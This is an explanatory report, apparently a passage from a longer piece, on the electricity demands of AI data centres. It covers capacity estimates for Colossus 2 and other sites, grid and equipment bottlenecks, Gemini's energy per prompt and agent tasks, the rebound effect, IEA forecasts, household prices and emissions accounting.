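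By late 2026, the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database had a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling. They hold an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing power. If AI chips elsewhere are equally efficient, the world total is about 44 gigawatts, with a range of 26 to 68 gigawatts because the 46 percent figure is uncertain.

### Where a site's power goes

AI chips account for only about 40 percent of a data centre's power at peak, Epoch AI estimates. Its ratios for Nvidia's Blackwell racks, and for a site that isn't run by one of the big cloud companies, give this breakdown for every 100 watts the chips draw:

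| Use | Watts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 100 | 41% |
| Other parts of the servers, such as ordinary processors and network links | 53 | 22% |
| Computing equipment outside the servers, such as switches | 21 | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 70 | 29% |
| Total | 244 | 100% |

By these ratios, all of Colossus 2 needs about 1.7 gigawatts at peak. Even if the new grid link supplies a full gigawatt, the turbines and batteries would have to supply the remaining 0.7.

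Better cooling can save only some of this power. At peak, Google and Amazon data centres typically need about 20 percent more power than their IT equipment uses, compared with 40 percent elsewhere. Cutting the overhead from 40 to 20 percent would reduce a site's total power use by 14 percent, and removing it altogether would reduce it by 29 percent. A typical year's improvement in chips would save about as much as removing the overhead, if the rest of the computing equipment became more efficient at the same pace.

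### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and power equipment. At that rate, Colossus 2 has cost about $47 billion so far.

The estimate uses the same cost per watt for every generation of chips because the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed. Spending and power demand therefore tend to rise together. Computing sold grows 2.5× a year and price-performance improves 1.49× a year, which implies that spending on new chips grows about 1.7× a year, close to the 1.8× growth in their power demand.

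The five largest builders of AI infrastructure plan capital spending of $660 billion to $690 billion in 2026, according to OraCore, a technology site. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites an estimate of $800 billion a year for all AI data centres. A data centre costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, including cooling, so the five companies' plans would pay for 22 to 23 gigawatts if they spent everything on AI sites. They also spend on warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, so the real number is lower.

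### What slows construction

Connecting to the grid is often the slowest step. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the United States has enough electricity but can't get it to where data centres need it. Before a new power plant or data centre can connect, the grid operator must study how it would change power flows and whether the network needs upgrades. The median wait to connect a power plant has risen from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months, according to the version of the article in *Works in Progress*.

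Many developers therefore plan to generate power on site, as xAI did. In *US Grid Constraints*, published by SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) predict that on-site generation will supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned on-site gas plants. That is nearly six times the power capacity of all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, so developers will probably not build all of it.

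GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the main suppliers of gas turbines, had little spare capacity, and the resulting shortage once looked likely to prevent the growth of AI data centres. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say the problem proved far easier to overcome than many had feared, because other companies sold gas engines and fuel cells instead.

Electrical transformers, which change the voltage of a power supply, are harder to replace. Buyers now wait four or five years for one, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI boom, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. The same article reports that the utility AEP Ohio has paused all new data-centre connections, and that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellation. SemiAnalysis considers such headlines overblown and expects 21 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026. The two totals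 are so far apart that they must cover different projects, so the share facing delays or cancellation depends on which projects are counted.

Local opposition is growing too. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a March Gallup survey in which 71 percent of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area, and a Pew survey in which 54 percent said data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 percent in January. Few of the largest projects have stopped so far. The map lists 96 projects that are operating or under construction and eight that are contested, blocked or cancelled, although its list of disputes is probably incomplete. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* describes how residents and campaigners in Memphis are fighting the turbines over permits and pollution.

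Finance can also limit growth, because a developer needs most of the $38 billion per gigawatt before the site earns anything. If AI revenue stalled, lenders could stop a project even if it had all the power it needed.

### Is power the binding constraint?

A constraint is binding if relaxing it would let companies build more. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the most acute constraint on American computing capacity. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) gives the figures most often used to support this view: data-centre power demand is growing 19 percent a year, while the grid is growing only 2 percent.

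These percentages exaggerate the present gap because data centres are a small part of total demand. They used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, so growth of 19 percent added only about 0.8 percent to the total. If their share reached 10.5 percent, the same growth rate would use all of the grid's 2 percent growth. A US government report projects a share of 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028, so this could happen within a few years.

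Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government, is more worried about the 2030s. Horton uses a projection in which American AI data centres grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030. Another tenfold rise would bring them to 500 gigawatts by 2035, more than the whole country uses today. The 5-gigawatt figure looks low, since Epoch AI's worldwide figure is 30 gigawatts and the United States has most of the world's AI computing power, but the two figures may measure different things. The second tenfold rise is a larger weakness, because it would also require chips and money on a scale that nobody has planned for.

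In December 2025, four Epoch AI researchers countered in a newsletter titled *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. In *The real bottleneck*, fullmetalresearcher supports this view by arguing that companies that spend so much on chips will pay extra for reliable electricity.

A rough calculation supports that reason. Suppose a site with one gigawatt of IT power needs 1.4 gigawatts in total at peak and averages 70 percent of that. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $690 million a year. Its servers and networking cost $6.5 billion a year if they last four years. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost by only about 10 percent.

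A company with chips ready to install would lose more by waiting six months for grid power than by paying double for electricity for five years. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues used for AI chips, $26 billion of equipment loses about $3.9 billion of its value in six months.

Colossus 2 fits this argument, since xAI found enough power for a gigawatt of computing in under two years. But some of that power came from turbines that lacked permits. Being willing to pay more also doesn't settle a dispute with a regulator or get a transformer delivered sooner. Companies that wait for permits, or that build where gas is scarce, may take much longer.

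So far, limited power supplies seem to have delayed individual projects and raised their costs without stopping the overall growth of AI data centres. Limited supplies of memory and chip packaging have also restricted how many chips companies could install in 2026, so more electricity alone would not have ended the shortage of computing capacity.

The largest sites may soon grow more slowly. If the power record kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's present size, it would reach about 4.3 gigawatts by the middle of 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by then, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, would have 2.3 gigawatts. Few sites of that size could still be built from scratch in time, though owners might expand existing sites or spread their chips over several. Computing capacity could grow faster than power. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents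 by January 2028, with a projected IT power of 1.6 gigawatts. Each H100-equivalent would then need about 440 watts, roughly half of what it needs at Colossus 2.

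## Google's Gemini: less energy per prompt, more electricity in total

Data centres keep using more electricity even though each calculation takes less. Google is a useful example because it has published energy figures for both a single AI request and the whole company. In May 2025, the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about what a television uses in nine seconds. That was one thirty-third of the figure a year earlier. Yet Google's total electricity use rose 37 percent in 2025, the largest increase in its history.

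### What Google counted

Google's researchers metered the machines that served Gemini and divided the energy used by the number of prompts over a day or longer (*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Most outsiders have to estimate energy from chip specifications.

| Part of the system | Wh per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 | 58% |
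| Ordinary processors and memory beside them | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods or failures | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and other overheads | 0.02 | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 | |

Many other studies count only the energy used by the AI chips, often in a heavily loaded test system. When Elsworth and colleagues did the same, using Google's most efficient data centres, they got 0.10 Wh per prompt.

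Google attributes a factor of 23 in the 33-fold fall in energy per prompt to better models and a factor of 1.4 to fuller use of the machines. These multiply to 32, which leaves almost nothing for better chips, and the study gives no separate factor for hardware. Google's chips probably did improve over the year, and the factor of 23 may include some of that gain. The methods Google lists, such as distillation and mixture of experts, have also lowered token prices.

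### A median of models

To find Google's median energy per prompt, Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average for each model behind the app, ranked the models by that average, and identified the model that served the middle prompt. The published figure is that model's average, not the energy used by the middle prompt itself.

The study uses a median because a few very long prompts can distort an average. But this kind of median can change sharply when users move between models. Suppose a large model uses 7.92 Wh per prompt and a small one uses 0.24 Wh. If the large model's share of prompts drops from 55 to 45 percent, the median falls 33-fold, while the average falls only 17 percent, from 4.46 to 3.70 Wh. Nothing suggests that Gemini's case was this extreme, but the study doesn't give the averages that would rule it out.

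The starting point also looks high. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh per prompt implies about 7.9 Wh in May 2024, well above an early outside estimate of 3 Wh for ChatGPT in 2023. If Gemini was unusually inefficient at first, some of the saving came from catching up with other systems.

Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, praises the study's detail but notes that it covers only text, leaves out the AI answers in Google Search, and gives no figures per token or for the most demanding prompts. The study also leaves out training, though this matters less for a single prompt than one might expect. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

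Google has not published a newer figure. Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* still compares May 2024 with May 2025 and says that nobody has independently verified the estimates.

### Long answers and agents

Other estimates for short answers are close to Google's. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the same parts of the system. The five that describe the standard version of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a typical large system, range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh. One is Google's measurement, three are modeled estimates from different groups, and one is a figure of 0.34 Wh that OpenAI's chief executive gave without explaining it.

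Longer tasks use far more energy, and the estimates are much less certain:

| Task | Wh | Range | Multiple of a short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 |
| Question about a very long text | 40 | – | 120 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 440 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 6,300 |

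Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from a single modelling study. The 150 Wh figure comes from the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who analysed logs of his own agent use. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, a reprint of his article, notes that the small figures for chatbots seem hard to reconcile with AI's total electricity use.

Bahi's database also includes one analyst's estimates of energy per million tokens: 1,950 Wh for output, 390 for new input and 39 for cached input. With these, an agent that repairs a program in 40 steps, using 40,000 output tokens, 98,000 new input tokens and 2.26 million cached ones, needs

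0.04 × 1,950 + 0.098 × 390 + 2.26 × 39 ≈ 204 Wh

No provider discloses the energy needed to reuse cached text. Hausfather considered values from 1 to 25 percent of the energy for new input, which would put this task's energy use between 125 and 337 Wh.

The International Energy Agency puts an agent request with reasoning at about 50 Wh, counting only the AI chips, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). If the rest of the system adds energy in the same proportion as it does for Gemini, the total is about 86 Wh. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an estimate of 33.8 Wh for one long GPT-5 prompt with 1,500 tokens of output, about five times what the per-token figures above imply. An agent task therefore probably uses hundreds of times as much energy as a short answer, but nobody has published a measurement from a leading commercial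 system.

### Where Google's extra electricity went

Google's data centres used 42 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, more than double the 2022 figure, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). The whole company used 43.6 TWh, according to Google's environmental report, cited in New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026). That is roughly 3.5 times its 2019 use, and annual growth rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 37 percent in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

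Short chats can explain very little of the 11.8 TWh rise in the data centres' annual electricity use. At 0.24 Wh per prompt, that rise would require 49 trillion extra prompts a year, or about 16 a day for every person on Earth. For comparison, OpenAI reported a billion ChatGPT messages a day in December 2024. At Google's rate, a service of that size would use 0.09 TWh a year, or 0.2 percent of what Google's data centres used.

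Most of the increase must have come from other work, such as training, longer AI tasks, video, Search and computing for cloud customers. The company's total doesn't show how much each contributed. When the study came out, the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao said that Google's totals looked "really bad" and that the figure per prompt was incomplete. Masley's *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI* quotes these remarks and disputes the article they appeared in. The figure per prompt and the total can both be right, because the total covers all of the company's electricity use.

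### The rebound effect

Total energy is the product of two numbers:

total energy = number of uses × energy per use

If the energy per prompt falls 33-fold, total energy use rises only if the number of prompts grows more than 33-fold. Suppose a service handles a million prompts a day at 7.92 Wh each, which comes to 7.92 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. If it cuts the energy to 0.24 Wh per prompt, it would have to handle more than 33 million prompts a day to use more electricity than before.

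| Growth in prompts | Total, MWh per day | Change in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | −97% |
| 10× | 2.4 | −70% |
| 33× | 7.92 | none |
| 50× | 12 | +52% |

A small change in what people use Gemini for can raise total electricity use as much as a large increase in prompts. If one prompt in a hundred becomes an agent task that uses 150 Wh, the average energy per prompt rises from 0.24 to 1.74 Wh. Total electricity use then exceeds its old level once the number of prompts has grown 4.6-fold.

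In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase Britain's use of coal. His example was Scottish ironmaking, where the coal needed per ton of iron fell by more than two thirds, but total coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. People bought more iron as it became cheaper, and more efficient steam engines became worth using in more places.

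Economists call the extra use that an efficiency gain causes the rebound effect, and usually express it as a share of the expected saving. Above 100 percent, the gain increases total energy use, which is known as the Jevons paradox. If prices fall as much as energy per use, a saving by a factor of s multiplies the total by

s^(ε − 1)

where ε is the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly use responds to price. With a 33-fold saving, an elasticity of 0.5 cuts the total by 83 percent, while an elasticity of 1.2 doubles it.

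A rising total does not by itself prove Jevons right, because some of the growth would have happened anyway. Suppose use grows 50-fold, as in the last row of the table, but would have grown 10-fold without the saving. The service would then have used 79.2 MWh a day with the old methods. At 10-fold growth, the new methods would have brought this down to 2.4 MWh, a saving of 76.8. Extra use raises the total to 12 MWh, so the rebound is

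(12 − 2.4) ÷ 76.8 = 12.5 percent

In this case, efficiency has saved a great deal of energy, even though the total has risen by half. But if use would not have grown without the efficiency gains, the same 50-fold growth gives a rebound of 153 percent.

Google's claims depend on this choice. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Brandt (2026) says that efficiency and clean energy avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, and that Google's footprint would otherwise have been five times as large. The calculation overstates the saving unless it allows for lower use at higher cost, because Google would probably not have offered AI so widely without its efficiency gains.

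### Telling the causes of growth apart

The best evidence would come from price changes that affected only some customers or products. OpenAI's price cuts of July 2026 come close, because they lowered the input price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model but not of its best one. Comparing the growth in use of the two models would help only if one also tracked customers who moved work between them. Randomly assigned discounts would be a better test, though only the companies could run it and see the results.

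ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026. Most people use free chatbots, so lower prices can't have attracted them. But OpenAI might not have served so many people for free if each answer had stayed expensive to produce.

A chip shortage makes it harder to tell how efficiency affects total electricity use. When every available chip is busy, a more efficient model frees chips for other work, and electricity use hardly changes. In the short run, electricity use depends on how many chips companies have installed. Over several years, efficiency could lead companies to buy fewer chips, or it could make AI so useful that they buy more. Koomey (2026), in *A short framing article about energy use and AI, just released*, argues that researchers may need new large-scale economic models to test such interactions, because current ones treat technological change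 too coarsely.

No published study seems to have measured the rebound effect for AI as a whole. Use has clearly grown faster than efficiency, but how much of the growth in use resulted from efficiency gains is unknown.

### AI's share of the world's electricity

The IEA estimates that data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, or 1.7 percent of the world's electricity. About two thirds of that went to ordinary data centres, which handle services such as email, video and online banking.

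| Type of data centre | 2025 estimate, TWh | 2030 forecast, TWh | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused | 155 | 465 | 3× |
| Other | 330 | 480 | 1.5× |
| Total | 485 | 945 | 1.9× |

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while the total for all data centres rose 17 percent. AI-focused centres accounted for nearly three quarters of that increase, though the division is approximate because some ordinary data centres also run AI. All data centres together contributed only about 8 percent of the growth in world electricity demand in 2025.

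The IEA also says the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If that applied to everything AI-focused data centres do, a 50 percent rise in electricity would mean 15 times as much work. The number of active users only tripled, so the rest would have to come from heavier use by each person, more demanding tasks and training.

Even the figures for past years are estimates. S&P Global's figure for 2025 is 788 TWh, over 60 percent above the IEA's. Our World in Data attributes almost two thirds of the gap to cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out. Much of the rest probably comes from different assumptions about how fully data centres use their capacity.

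Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, estimated that US data centres used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023 and forecast that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, which implies growth of 13 to 27 percent a year. Our World in Data estimates that data centres now use 5 percent of American electricity, and AI-focused ones about 2 percent. Data centres use a much larger share in some places, including over a quarter of the electricity in Virginia and over a fifth in Ireland.

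### Forecasts that were too high

In 1999, the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020, according to a paper by the energy analyst Amory Lovins that McKibben cites in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?* Data centres, which are only part of information technology, used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023.

Such forecasts underestimated efficiency gains. Eric Masanet and colleagues calculated in *Science* in 2020 that the work done by the world's data centres grew 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their energy use rose only 6 percent. Companies had moved work from small, half-empty server rooms to large cloud centres, where many customers share each machine.

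A more recent forecast also looks too high. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* cites an estimate that data centres' electricity use could approach 1,050 TWh by 2026. To reach that from the IEA's figure of 485 TWh, their use would have had to double in a single year. The forecast may have included cryptocurrency, but even from S&P Global's higher figure, use would have had to grow by a third.

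The energy savings of the 2010s will be hard to repeat. Cooling and other overheads add only 9 percent to the energy that Google's computing equipment uses, so Google has little left to gain there. Other operators can save more, since the industry average is 54 percent. AI models may still become far more efficient, but so far developers have used efficiency gains to do more work.

Current forecasts to 2030 also have firmer support, because companies are already building many of the sites. Growth in 2025 matched the IEA's projection, and its forecast for 2030 has barely changed in a year. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, attributes this to equipment shortages, which limit growth despite the boom in spending. Ostrovsky extends recent trends to reach a much higher figure, estimating that American AI data centres alone could need 100 gigawatts by 2030. The IEA's 465 TWh for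 AI-focused centres worldwide is an average of only 53 gigawatts. Ostrovsky's figure is closer to peak demand than average demand, but that explains only part of the difference.

### Household electricity prices

A large new customer can raise or lower other people's bills. Much of the cost of a power grid is fixed, so spreading it over more sales lowers the price of each unit. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data centre buys another 2 TWh and the grid has room, that charge falls to 8.3 cents. But if serving the data centre requires new plants and lines that cost $300 million a year, and all customers pay the same rate, the charge rises to 10.8 cents.

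Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that growth in electricity demand went along with lower average retail prices in American states. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centres, often saw smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. This doesn't prove that data centres kept prices down, since their owners look for places with cheap and plentiful power.

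More recent evidence is less reassuring. Wholesale electricity prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some analysts blame the grid operator's demand forecasts rather than actual use. They note that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

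Wholesale power is only one part of a household bill, and regulators can make data centres pay for the equipment they need. Google says its contracts cover the full cost of the power it uses. Households face the greatest risk when a utility builds for a data centre that opens late or uses less power than planned, because other customers may then pay for the unused equipment.

### Emissions

Google's emissions from electricity rose or fell in 2025, depending on the accounting method. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grids that supply its sites. The market-based method credits Google for the clean energy it buys under contract, even if that energy enters the grid at another time or place. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* lists location-based emissions of 15.1 million tonnes and market-based emissions of 2.8 million tonnes.

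The market-based figure fell 3 percent, but the location-based figure rose by more than a third, judging by Google's electricity use and the average emissions of its grids in 2024. Those grids produced about 345 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in both years, so the improvement in the market-based figure came from contracts. These contracts can help finance new wind and solar farms, but they don't mean that Google's data centres run entirely on clean power. On average across its sites, 65 percent of the data centres' electricity was carbon-free in 2025, slightly less than the year before.

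The choice of method also changes the emissions figure in the Gemini study. Elsworth and colleagues used the market-based method and got 0.023 grams for the electricity behind the median prompt. The location-based method would give 0.083 grams, which is 3.6 times as much but still tiny.

Making and delivering equipment and building data centres added more emissions. Google's supply-chain emissions rose 25 percent, and its total emissions, calculated using the market-based method for electricity, rose 18 percent. Using less energy per prompt reduces the emissions from making servers only if it also means that Google needs fewer of them.

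Data centres cause less than 1 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. The IEA expects their emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which would be 2 percent of all emissions from electricity generation. Local pollution can matter more to residents. In Memphis, University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can worsen lung disease, spiked in neighbourhoods near xAI's first data centre after the company installed gas turbines.
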